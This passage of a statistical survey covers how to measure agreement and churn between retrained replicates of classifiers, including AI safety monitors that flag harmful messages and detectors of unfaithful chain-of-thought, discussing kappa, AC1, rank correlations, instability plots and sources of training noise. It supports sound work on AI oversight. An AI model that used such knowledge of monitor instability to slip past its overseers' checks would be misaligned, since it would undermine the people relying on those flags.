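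He also derives how the paradox arises. Suppose that each rater correctly classifies 95% of positives and 95% of negatives, and that the raters make their errors independently. They are both right on 90.25% of items and both wrong on 0.25%, so raw agreement is 90.5% whatever the share of positives. But kappa, by Gwet's formula, falls from 0.81 when half of the items are positive to 0.14 when 1% are. Many statisticians have regarded this dependence on prevalence as a defect because the raters are equally skilled in both cases.

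For a monitor, however, the low kappa is informative. With 1% harmful messages, each of these raters flags 5.9% of all messages, and most of those flags are false alarms. Because the false alarms are independent, few of them recur. The two raters share flags on only 1.15% of messages, and positive agreement is 0.19. Four fifths of one rater's flags are missing from the other's, which a kappa of 0.14 reflects much better than a raw agreement of 90.5%. The same applies to Gwet's 125 people if the rare category is the flag, because one monitor raised two flags, the other raised five, and they had none in common.

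Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when two models flag at different rates. Suppose two models agree on 60 of 100 messages. If both flag 70, kappa is 0.05. If one flags 70 and the other flags 30, kappa rises to 0.31, because independent models with such different flag rates would agree less often. A replicate whose threshold has drifted can therefore get a higher kappa than one that kept its flag rate. Scott's pi also rises, but only to 0.20. Reports of kappa should include both models' flag rates.

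### Gwet's AC1 and the objection to it

Gwet's remedy is a different model of chance. He assumes that a rater classifies some items with certainty, and correctly, and tosses a fair coin for the rest. Chance agreement is then the probability that the raters agree and that at least one of them was guessing. Once somebody guesses, agreement has probability 1/2. The share of items with a guess is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by $4\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is 1 when the raters use both labels equally often and close to 0 when they nearly always use the same one. Multiplying the two gives

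$$p_e = 2\bar p(1-\bar p), \qquad AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

For more than two raters, $p_o$ is again the average self-consistency. For the 10,000 messages, $p_e$ is 0.0198 and AC1 is 0.99. For Gwet's 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

Gwet supports AC1 with a simulation in which 95% of items are positive and both raters guess 5% of the time. Kappa fell short of the "true" reliability by 32 to 39% on average, depending on the number of items, while AC1 was off by less than 1%. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that the true value comes from the same framework Gwet used to derive AC1, so it is unsurprising that AC1 comes closer to it.

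Their main objection is that AC1 subtracts $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is the probability that two independent raters with the same flag rate disagree. AC1 thus compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. When raw agreement is fixed, AC1 rises and kappa falls as one class becomes more common. Vach and Gerke give the example of two raters who each rate 90% of items positive and agree on 80% of items, the minimum those rates allow. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. *Reliability and measurement error* contains a similar case in which two radiologists each call 5 of 200 films abnormal, but never the same film. They agree on 95% of the films, and AC1 works out to 0.95.

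The following table varies the number of shared flags in the monitor example while each replicate still flags 100 of 10,000 messages.

| Shared flags | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.980 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (as expected by chance) | 98.0% | 0 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 99.2% | 0.60 | 0.992 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
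| 90 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At this flag rate, AC1 cannot fall below 0.98 even if the models have no flags in common, because it counts agreement on the thousands of messages that neither model flags.

Gwet's own model leads to the same conclusion. A monitor that flags 1% of messages can decide at most 2% of them by coin toss, because half of the tosses produce a flag. If two monitors are at this limit, all of their flags come from coin tosses, and they share about one flag in a hundred. Gwet's formula still puts their true reliability at 0.98, because both are certain and correct about 96% of the messages. That figure is fair if reliability means knowing that an ordinary message is harmless, but it doesn't help an overseer decide how much weight to give a flag.

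The effect matters when comparing AC1 between datasets. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports an AC1 of 0.78 between two models on posts that the social network Bluesky had already moderated, and higher values on three other sets of posts. Those three sets contain many more safe posts, so AC1 could well be higher there even if the models agreed no better about the unsafe ones.

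### Choosing a statistic

| Situation | Main statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare flags | Positive agreement | Flag counts, and the share of flags that vanish in each direction |
| Balanced classes | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement and both flag rates |
| More than two replicates | Fleiss' kappa | The distribution of self-consistency over items |
| Ordered grades | Weighted kappa, or alpha with an ordinal distance | The weights |
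| Missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha | How many verdicts are missing, and on which items |

Positive agreement works well for rare flags because chance hardly affects it. Two independent models that each flag 1% of items would have a positive agreement of only about 0.01. If each flagged half of the items, their positive agreement would be 0.5, so a value of 0.6 would be barely better than chance. A chance-corrected statistic is therefore better for balanced classes. It matters little which one is used, because when both models flag half of the items, kappa, Scott's pi and AC1 all use a chance agreement of 1/2 and give the same value.

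Feinstein and Cicchetti wanted separate figures for agreement on positives and on negatives. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment, No. 2* (2002) accepts the point and warns against expecting a summary coefficient to answer every specific question about a study. In the monitor example, agreement is 0.996 on negatives and 0.60 on positives, and a single coefficient can't convey both.

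Ordered grades raise a different issue. If judges rate the severity of an answer from 1 to 3, a change from 2 to 3 is less serious than a change from 1 to 3, but ordinary kappa counts them equally. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. In terms of disagreement it is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{kl}}{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{Ak}\,p_{Bl}},$$

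where $p_{kl}$ is the share of items that A grades $k$ and B grades $l$, $p_{Ak}$ and $p_{Bl}$ are the shares of those grades in each rater's output, and $w_{kl}$ is the penalty for the pair. A common penalty is the squared distance $(k-l)^2$.

If two judges grade the same 90 answers from 1 to 3, each use every grade 30 times, and differ on 24 answers, ordinary kappa is 0.60 regardless of how far apart their grades are. With squared penalties, weighted kappa is 0.80 if all 24 differences are between neighbouring grades and 0.20 if all are between grades 1 and 3. With penalties proportional to the distance, the values are 0.70 and 0.40. Because the choice of penalty affects the result considerably, the analyst should fix it before looking at the labels. Krippendorff's alpha and AC2, the weighted form of AC1, can also take ordered grades.

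Verdicts may be missing because a language-model judge declined to answer, its output was unreadable or a run broke off. Fleiss' kappa in its usual form needs the same number of labels for every item. Alpha can use any item with at least two labels, and *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* notes that Gwet's coefficient can also handle missing data. But no formula can correct for verdicts that are not missing at random. For example, if B fails to answer on 20 of the 40 messages that only A flagged, those messages drop out and alpha rises from 0.60 to 0.66, even though B has become less useful. If refusals are common, treating "no verdict" as a third label is safer.

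The choice of test items can matter more than the choice of statistic. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens write in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom sampling of items can substantially bias the estimated agreement. Test sets for monitors often contain about as many harmful messages as harmless ones, so that there are enough of each to measure accuracy. The two raters who are each right 95% of the time would have a kappa of 0.81 on such a set, but 0.14 on traffic with 1% harmful messages. None of these statistics uses the true labels, so a team can run its replicates on a large random sample of unlabeled traffic and measure agreement at the flag rate that the monitor will have in use.

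*Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019) documents an R package that computes Cohen's, Fleiss', Krippendorff's and Gwet's coefficients, with several sets of weights.

### Verbal labels are conventions

Many papers translate kappa into words. The usual scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who published it in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets it beside a later version by Douglas Altman:

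| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0–0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Negative | Poor | No term |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary but recommended the scale as a useful guideline, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The cut-offs don't correspond to any level of harm or cost. In the monitor example, agreement is "moderate" with 60 shared flags and "substantial" with 62. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Losing 40% of flags may be tolerable if each flag only adds a transcript to a reading list, but intolerable if each one suspends an account.

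Researchers also apply the words inconsistently. Majumdar and colleagues call a kappa of 0.813 between their human annotators "substantial", but that value is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Using the scale for AC1 is a worse mistake. Vach and Gerke reject this use, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. On this scale, the two monitors with 60 shared flags would have moderate agreement by kappa and almost perfect agreement by AC1. Two monitors with no shared flags would also have almost perfect agreement by AC1.

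### Intervals for agreement

An agreement statistic has two sources of sampling error, the choice of test items and the choice of replicates. One can estimate the error from the items by resampling the rows of the table with replacement, drawing whole groups where items are related, and recomputing the statistic each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

For the two monitors, this gives an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.68 for positive agreement. The interval is wide for a test set of 10,000 messages because only the 140 messages with at least one flag affect the result. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 14 such messages, and the interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.85.

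Kappa also varies widely between samples when one class is rare. In Gwet's simulation with 95% positives, its standard deviation between samples of 100 items was 0.16, compared with 0.03 for AC1. This comparison overstates AC1's advantage, because its possible values also lie closer together when one class is rare. With 20 items, the variance formula for kappa gave on average about a fifth of the true variance, so such formulas are unreliable when the test set contains few flags.

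A confidence interval that accounts only for the sampling of items applies only to the replicates at hand. In an example from *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008), nine psychologists assigned 40 images of adolescents to one of five stages of physical development. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.63, and dropping one psychologist raised it to 0.69. The 95% interval was 0.54 to 0.72 when it accounted only for the sampling of images, and 0.48 to 0.78 when it also accounted for the sampling of psychologists. Only the narrower interval would support the claim that agreement exceeds 0.5.

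Gwet's variance formula adds a term for the raters. For $r$ replicates from a large population it is approximately

$$SE^2_{\text{replicates}} \approx \frac{4}{r}\,s^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the replicates' individual agreement scores, each measuring one replicate's chance-corrected agreement with the others. The factor of 4 arises because every pair involves two replicates, so that one unusual replicate has twice the influence on an average over pairs that it would have on an ordinary average. If ten replicates have scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error from this source is about 0.03. It has to be combined with the error from the items by adding the squares.

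The bootstrap can cover both sources by drawing items and replicates with replacement in every resample. Gwet suggests bootstrap intervals for small and moderate samples, where the distribution of an agreement coefficient is usually skewed. When a resample contains the same replicate twice, the analyst must leave out that pair, because the two copies agree on every item. With ten replicates, such pairs make up a tenth of all pairs on average, so keeping them would make churn look about 10% lower than it is.

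Two replicates form only one pair, and resampling them yields only that pair or copies of one model. The data therefore contain no information about how much agreement would vary between other pairs, and a team can report only the interval from the items. A third replicate is enough to show whether the first pair was unusual, but a usable estimate of the spread requires more than three.

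## Measuring agreement between scores, rankings and flags

A label records only which side of the operating threshold a score fell on. With a threshold of 0.5, two replicates that score a transcript at 0.49 and 0.51 give it different labels, and so do two that score it at 0.05 and 0.95. The size of the gap between scores matters when reviewers read flagged transcripts in order of score, or when a team may move the threshold later. It also helps show whether churn comes from borderline items or from models whose scores are far apart.

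Bhojanapalli and colleagues looked into this with a measure they call surrogate churn. If two models give class $k$ the probabilities $f_k$ and $g_k$, it is the average over items of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left|\left(\frac{f_k}{\max f}\right)^{\alpha}-\left(\frac{g_k}{\max g}\right)^{\alpha}\right|.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 contribute 0.04, while scores of 0.05 and 0.95 contribute 0.95. A very large $\alpha$ pushes every ratio below 1 towards zero, so the measure becomes ordinary churn. Repeated runs of the networks still differed substantially at $\alpha = 1$, so near-ties between classes can't explain all of the churn.

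### Distance and correlation

Suppose three replicates score the same ten transcripts:

| Transcript | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

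B's scores are all 0.10 higher than A's. C's scores also differ from A's by 0.10, but five are higher and five are lower. With a threshold of 0.5, A flags two transcripts, B flags six and C flags three.

| Statistic | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that differ | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Symmetric KL divergence | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.91 |
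| Lin's concordance correlation | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.92 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 1 | 0.78 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top three | 1 | 0.50 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, whatever the line's position or (positive) slope, so it is 1 for A and B even though they disagree on four labels. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, describe a Pearson correlation close to 1 as strong agreement between two models' estimates, which is right only if the points also lie near the diagonal, where the two estimates are equal.

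The mean absolute difference is the easiest statistic to interpret because it is in the units of the score. However, it gives a move from 0.01 to 0.11 the same weight as a move from 0.50 to 0.60, although the first multiplies the estimated risk by eleven. The symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes account of this. For two scores $p$ and $q$ that represent probabilities, it is

$$(p-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right),$$

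which is 0.25 for the first move and 0.04 for the second. Some authors halve it. It is infinite if one model gives a score of exactly 0 or 1 and the other does not, so a single overconfident score can dominate the average.

Lin's concordance correlation, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, lowers the Pearson correlation when the two models differ in their average score or in the spread of their scores:

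$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{AB}}{s_A^2+s_B^2+(\bar A-\bar B)^2}.$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average scores, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ the variances, and $s_{AB}$ the covariance.

The intraclass correlation extends the idea to any number of replicates. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{shifts}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}},$$

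where $\sigma^2_{\text{shifts}}$ comes from replicates that score everything higher or lower. A "consistency" version omits this term and is 1 for A and B, so a report needs to state which version it uses.

Both coefficients also depend on the test set. If retraining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are no shifts, the intraclass correlation is 0.90 when the items' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.50 when their standard deviation is 0.1. Adding obviously harmful and obviously harmless transcripts will raise the coefficient without making the monitor more stable.

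### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Rankings matter when people can review only a limited number of cases. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A and C order 40 of the 45 pairs alike, so tau is 35/45, or 0.78. Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scoring items from each model, usually by Jaccard overlap.

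A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that two models put the same items at the top. Suppose two models rank 10,000 transcripts identically, except that one swaps the top hundred with the next hundred. Only 10,000 of about 50 million pairs change order, so tau is 0.9996, but a team that reads the top hundred would read completely different transcripts depending on which model it used. When comparing the top $k$ items, the best choice of $k$ is the number that someone will act on. For a reward model that picks the best of several answers, that number is 1.

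*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) applied these measures to models that select patients for a care manager to contact. The models used hospital records to predict emergency admissions within the next 30 days, including admissions for particular conditions. For each task, the researchers trained ten neural networks and ten logistic regressions on the same data with different seeds. The networks' top-$k$ lists overlapped less than the logistic regressions' lists at every $k$, and the overlap shrank as the lists got shorter.

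Their networks for diabetes admissions had an average tau of 0.59, so two runs ordered about one in five pairs of patients differently. The team also computed a weighted tau, which gives the patient at rank $r$ a weight of $1/(r+1)$ and counts each reversed pair by the sum of its two patients' weights. The weighted tau was 0.83, so much of the reordering was among low-risk patients whom nobody would have contacted.

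### Agreement is not discrimination

Unlike the statistics above, which compare scores with each other, the c-statistic from the heart-attack example compares scores with the true labels. It is also known as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Swapping two harmful transcripts in a ranking leaves the AUC unchanged, even if the swap changes which of them makes the review list. On the diabetes task, the network that Lopez-Martinez and colleagues evaluated had a higher AUC than logistic regression (0.89 against 0.83), but the logistic regressions agreed with each other much better, with a tau of 0.91.

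Models with the same AUC can also perform very differently at a particular threshold. Yusufujiang and colleagues compared modelling techniques, not retrainings, on 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Three of their models had an AUC of 0.84. At a threshold of 2% risk, unpenalized logistic regression correctly ruled out thrombosis in 31% of the patients without it, and a neural network did so in 75%. Ridge logistic regression, which shrinks the predictors' weights, ruled it out in none because it put every patient above the threshold.

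The size of a difference between risk estimates can be misleading, as two patients in the same dataset show. For one patient, the three models gave risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which is enough to change the decision. For the other, the estimates from all five techniques ranged from 3% to 37%, but all were above the threshold.

### How score noise becomes flips

Suppose that an item's score varies from one retraining to the next with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that this noise is normal. With a threshold $t$, a retrained model flags the item with probability

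$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two retrained models disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Mean score above the threshold | Models that flag the item | Pairs of models that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 69% | 43% |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 27% |
| 2 standard deviations | 98% | 4% |
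| 3 standard deviations | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, train each kind of model 100 times and record the width of the central 95% of a person's scores and the share of model pairs that disagree on the decision. In a simulation with 500 training examples, logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers were both about 73% accurate. But for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the central 95% of scores spanned 0.26 with logistic regression and 0.49 with the network.

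The central 95% of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so these ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 0.07 and 0.13. The decision threshold in the simulation was about 0.53. If a person's scores centre on 0.45, the formula predicts that 20% of pairs of logistic regressions and 39% of pairs of networks will disagree about that person.

Miller and Blume found that the networks' estimates varied most for high-risk patients in the heart-attack data that Riley and Collins also used. The threshold was only 0.07, so much of this variation did not change any decisions.

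There is also a shortcut from score differences to churn that doesn't require normal noise. Two models give an item different labels exactly when the threshold lies between their scores. If scores are spread fairly evenly around the threshold,

$$\text{churn} \approx f(t) \times \text{mean absolute difference},$$

where $f(t)$ is the share of items per unit of score near the threshold. In the table of ten transcripts, four of A's scores lie within 0.10 below the threshold, so $f(t)$ is 0.4/0.10 = 4. Multiplying by B's shift of 0.10 gives the observed churn of 40%. The mean absolute difference should come from items near the threshold, because an average over the whole test set may consist mostly of obviously harmless items with steady scores.

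The formula that assumes normal noise can fail for scores close to 0 or 1, where the noise is skewed, and for replicates that fall into two clusters. With enough replicates, counting flags directly is safer.

### Keeping the threshold or resetting it

After retraining its monitor, a team can keep the old numerical threshold or choose a new one that gives the same false-positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) as before. The two policies can produce very different amounts of churn.

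A and B disagree on four transcripts if the threshold stays at 0.5. If the team raises B's threshold to 0.6 to compensate for the shift, the two models flag the same two transcripts. Resetting the threshold removes the effect of any change that leaves the ranking intact, but it can't undo a change in the ranking. If the team sets each threshold so that the model flags three transcripts, A and B agree completely, but A flags transcript 8 and C flags transcript 6 instead.

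Resetting the threshold also adds some noise. If each retraining uses a new sample of 1,000 harmless transcripts to set a 1% false-positive rate, the true rate will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 transcripts, this falls to 0.1 points. The validation transcripts also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on.

Resetting the threshold after retraining makes sense when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases or when the scores only rank cases. It is less suitable when the score itself has a meaning, such as a probability. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, moving the threshold to 14% would change the treatment policy. It is better to recalibrate the model so that a predicted risk of 10% again matches an actual risk of 10%.

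Because the retraining experiment stores scores, the team can compute churn with both fixed and reset thresholds. The relevant figure is the one for the threshold policy the team will follow. If churn is much lower with reset thresholds, shifts in the score scale are causing most of the disagreement, and more consistent rankings would help little.

### Riley and Collins's four levels

Riley and Collins illustrate their four levels of stability with the simulation mentioned earlier. Each simulated person has one useful predictor, which equals the log-odds of the event and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and ten predictors that are pure noise. They fitted logistic regressions to development samples of 50 to 5,000 people, using a lasso penalty, which shrinks the predictors' weights and sets some to zero.

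The average estimate (level 1) stabilizes fairly quickly as the development sample grows. With 50 people, it fell between 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of the models, and with 5,000 between 0.49 and 0.51. With 100 people, the shape of the whole distribution of estimates (level 2) differed noticeably from model to model, and many models were poorly calibrated. At the same sample size, the average estimate for a subgroup with low values of the useful predictor (level 3) mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.3.

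Risk estimates for individuals (level 4) were the least stable. For a person with a true risk near 0.5, estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85 across models trained on 100 people. Even with 5,000 people, such a person's estimates varied by about 0.1 around the true value.

A common rule for the minimum sample size doesn't prevent this. To estimate an overall risk of 0.5 to within 0.05, a study needs

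$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

people. At that size the average estimate and the calibration curves were reasonably stable, but individual estimates still varied widely. Someone who checks only a monitor's overall flag rate could make the same mistake.

The simulation varies only the sample, within one modelling strategy and one population. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) varied more, using 59,400 models to estimate ovarian cancer risk for the same 100 patients. More training data considerably reduced the uncertainty from sampling, but the uncertainty from modelling choices, measurement procedures and differences between populations remained large and could far exceed the sampling uncertainty. A narrow range in a bootstrap experiment therefore doesn't mean that another competent team would have produced a similar score.

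### Reading the instability plots

With real data nobody knows the true risks, so Riley and Collins compare each bootstrap model with the original model, the one a team intends to use. They propose several plots:

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Sign of instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction instability | Original score | Every bootstrap model's score for the same item | Points spread far above and below the diagonal |
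| MAPE instability | Original score | The item's average absolute difference from the original score | High values, especially near the threshold |
| Calibration instability | Estimated risk | Observed frequency, with one curve per model | Curves that fan out |
| Classification instability | Original score | Share of bootstrap models that give the other label | High values far from the threshold |

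A prediction instability plot shows each item's original score on the horizontal axis, with a vertical strip of points above it. Dashed lines usually mark the middle 95% of each strip. Adding a horizontal line at the operating threshold helps, because the label is in doubt wherever a strip crosses that line. For a lasso model that Riley and Collins built from 752 heart-attack patients, the strip at an original risk of 0.4 ran from about 0.2 to 0.6, so it would cross a threshold of 0.5 but stay well above a threshold of 0.1.

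They call this range a stability interval and not a confidence interval, since it makes no claim to contain the person's true risk.

MAPE, the mean absolute prediction error, is the average distance between an item's bootstrap scores and its original score. It measures disagreement, not error, despite its name. Some items can have a large MAPE even when the average across items is low. With 300 patients and a plain logistic regression, average MAPE was 0.03, but the highest individual value was 0.17.

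The classification instability plot shows, for each item, the share of bootstrap models that label it differently from the original model. In a stable classifier, this share peaks for items scored near the threshold and is close to zero for the rest. For the heart-attack model built from 500 patients, Riley and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 and found that some patients with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15 to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model.

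Unlike pairwise disagreement, the index always compares retrained models with the original model. For the item that 84% of models flag, the index is 16% if the original model flags it and 84% if it doesn't. Averaged over all the models that could have been the original, this is 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.84, the same 27% as the pairwise disagreement. An index above 50% means that most retrained models disagree with the model in use.

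### Two medical applications from 2026

In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2026) used these plots on a lasso model built from 6,021 children. The model estimates a child's risk of poor mental health at age seven from information available around birth, with a high-risk threshold of 8%. For a child with an original risk of 20%, the bootstrap range was 10% to 30%. This range is wide but entirely above the threshold, so the child would almost always still be classified as high-risk. The classification index was close to zero for most children except those with an estimated risk near 8%.

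Average MAPE was 0.008, which the team describes as very low instability. However, this is a fifth of the median predicted risk of 0.04, which makes it look less negligible. The model also discriminates poorly, with a c-statistic of 0.66. At the 8% threshold, it classified 750 children as high-risk, 94 of whom went on to have poor mental health, and missed another 210 who did.

*MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* (Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Its logistic regression, developed with only 49 patients, uses three features of a brain scan to predict whether a patient with acromegaly, a growth-hormone disorder, will respond to a drug. Repeating the feature selection and fitting on 1,000 bootstrap samples gave an average MAPE of 0.176 and an average classification index of 0.263, so on average about a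 quarter of the bootstrap models classified a patient differently from the original model. For 6 of the 49 patients, most bootstrap models predicted the opposite of the original model.

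## Finding the source of the disagreement

The remedy for high churn depends on its source. If the churn comes from the training sample, more data should help. If it comes from the seed, averaging several models can help without new data. If the models differ only because graphics processors round sums differently from run to run, exactly repeatable arithmetic would remove the disagreement. Teams usually look for the source by varying one factor and holding the others fixed. The separate effects rarely add up to the total, so the results need careful interpretation.

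### Isolating one source at a time

A single seed often controls several random choices, so changing it changes all of them. To separate their effects, the experimenter can give each choice its own random-number generator, or store the choices from one run and reuse them in the next.

| Source | What changes between runs | What stays the same | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The bootstrap sample | Initial weights and settings | The order of examples cannot carry over to different examples |
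| Initial weights | The starting values | The stored sequence of training batches | Other random choices may share the same generator |
| Data order | The shuffling, and any random changes to the examples | Saved initial weights | The whole sequence must be stored or reproducible |
| Dropout | Which neurons switch off at each step | Initial weights and batches | Turning dropout off altogether changes the learning process |
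| Hardware arithmetic | Nothing that the team controls | Everything else | It needs a comparison with exactly repeatable arithmetic |
| Choice among equally good models | The model itself | The data and the required accuracy | It needs a search, since a new seed may not find the alternatives |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues separated initial weights, data order and hardware for their CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with five runs in each setting. To fix the data order, they generated every batch in advance, including the random alterations that such training makes to the pictures, and reused the batches in every run. On ordinary processors, the results were:

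| Held fixed | Still varying | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Initial weights and data order | 7.96% |
| Data order | Initial weights | 7.87% |
| Initial weights | Data order | 5.74% |
| Both | Nothing | 0% |

Average accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 91.8% in all four settings, so it gave no hint of these differences.

### Why the effects do not add up

The apparent effect of data order on churn depends on what else varies. Randomizing the order raises churn from 0 to 5.74% when nothing else varies, but only from 7.87% to 7.96% when the initial weights also vary, a difference well within the experiment's error. A team that fixed its data order but let the initial weights vary would therefore barely reduce churn.

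The subtraction used for the crossed design splits the total of 7.96 points into 2.2 for initial weights, 0.1 for data order and 5.7 for their interaction. The interaction, at 71% of the total, is so large because the effect of a data order on a model depends on the model's initial weights.

The underlying reason is that training can amplify small differences. Suppose two runs use the same batches and their weights differ by a small amount $\delta_t$ after $t$ steps. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the difference after the next step is approximately

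$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. The difference grows if the curvature is negative, or if it is so strongly positive that each step overshoots by more than the original distance. At 10% growth per step, a difference of one part in ten million would reach full size in about 170 steps.

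The gap between the two runs cannot grow forever, because both have to fit the same training data. Once the runs are far apart, the approximation fails and the gap levels off. The disagreement between the finished models then depends mainly on how varied the possible solutions are, and much less on the size of the initial difference. A second source of randomness adds little because the first has already driven the runs apart.

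The hardware results fit this account. On graphics processors, the weights of runs that differed only through rounding diverged within 100 steps, whereas on ordinary processors the weights were still identical after 10,000. Rounding alone caused 3.7% churn, nearly half of the total from all sources. But when the data order already varied, moving to graphics processors raised churn only from 5.74% to 5.85%.

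According to Jordan, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit in the starting weights and got as much churn as between runs with entirely different seeds. Jordan reproduced this but found that it depended on how long training lasted. In the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, models with the same initial weights remained more alike than models with different ones, so differences between runs were evidently not fully amplified.

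Published rankings of the sources conflict. Jordan notes that Fort and colleagues (2019), using a lower learning rate than was optimal, found that initial weights matter more than data order. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the same, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found the reverse. When the sources interact strongly, a ranking from one setup may not hold in another. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also used the same training set in every run, so their figures don't compare the effect of the seed with that of the sample. For logistic regression, the sample matters more, because the seed has almost no effect. For a neural network, a team can only find out by running the crossed design on its own learning process.

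Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, which helps when someone needs to audit it, but the labels remain just as arbitrary. A team that retrains with the same data, seed and arithmetic will see no churn because it has repeated the same random choices. Adding a few examples to the dataset changes the batches, and the runs can diverge again.

### Evidence from language models

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how initial weights and data order affect pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. They trained models with 300 million parameters: five with both varying, five with only the initial weights varying, and five with only the data order varying. They then compared the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, on text outside the training set.

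| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss | Share of the variance with both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0082 | 100% |
| Initial weights | 0.0076 | 86% |
| Data order | 0.0072 | 77% |

If the two effects were independent and additive, their variances would add up to 163% of the observed total, and the standard deviation with both effects present would be about 0.0105. Kim and colleagues take the result as support for the earlier finding that a small amount of instability is enough to cause most of the variance.

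The numbers fit that interpretation but can't establish it. A standard deviation estimated from five runs has a standard error of roughly a third of its value, so 0.0105 and 0.0082 are not clearly different, and 0.0076 and 0.0072 are even closer. The experiment also measured average loss, not changes in individual labels.

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, applied the one-at-a-time method to an oversight signal: detectors that test whether a language model's written chain of thought reflects the computation that produced its answer. They measured instability by how often a detector's verdict changed after an alteration that should not affect it, such as a paraphrase of the reasoning. They retrained two detectors, including their own, SIFT, and recorded how much each source added to this rate.

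| | Attribution-consistency detector | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention dropout | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Initial weights | 0.082 | 0.028 |
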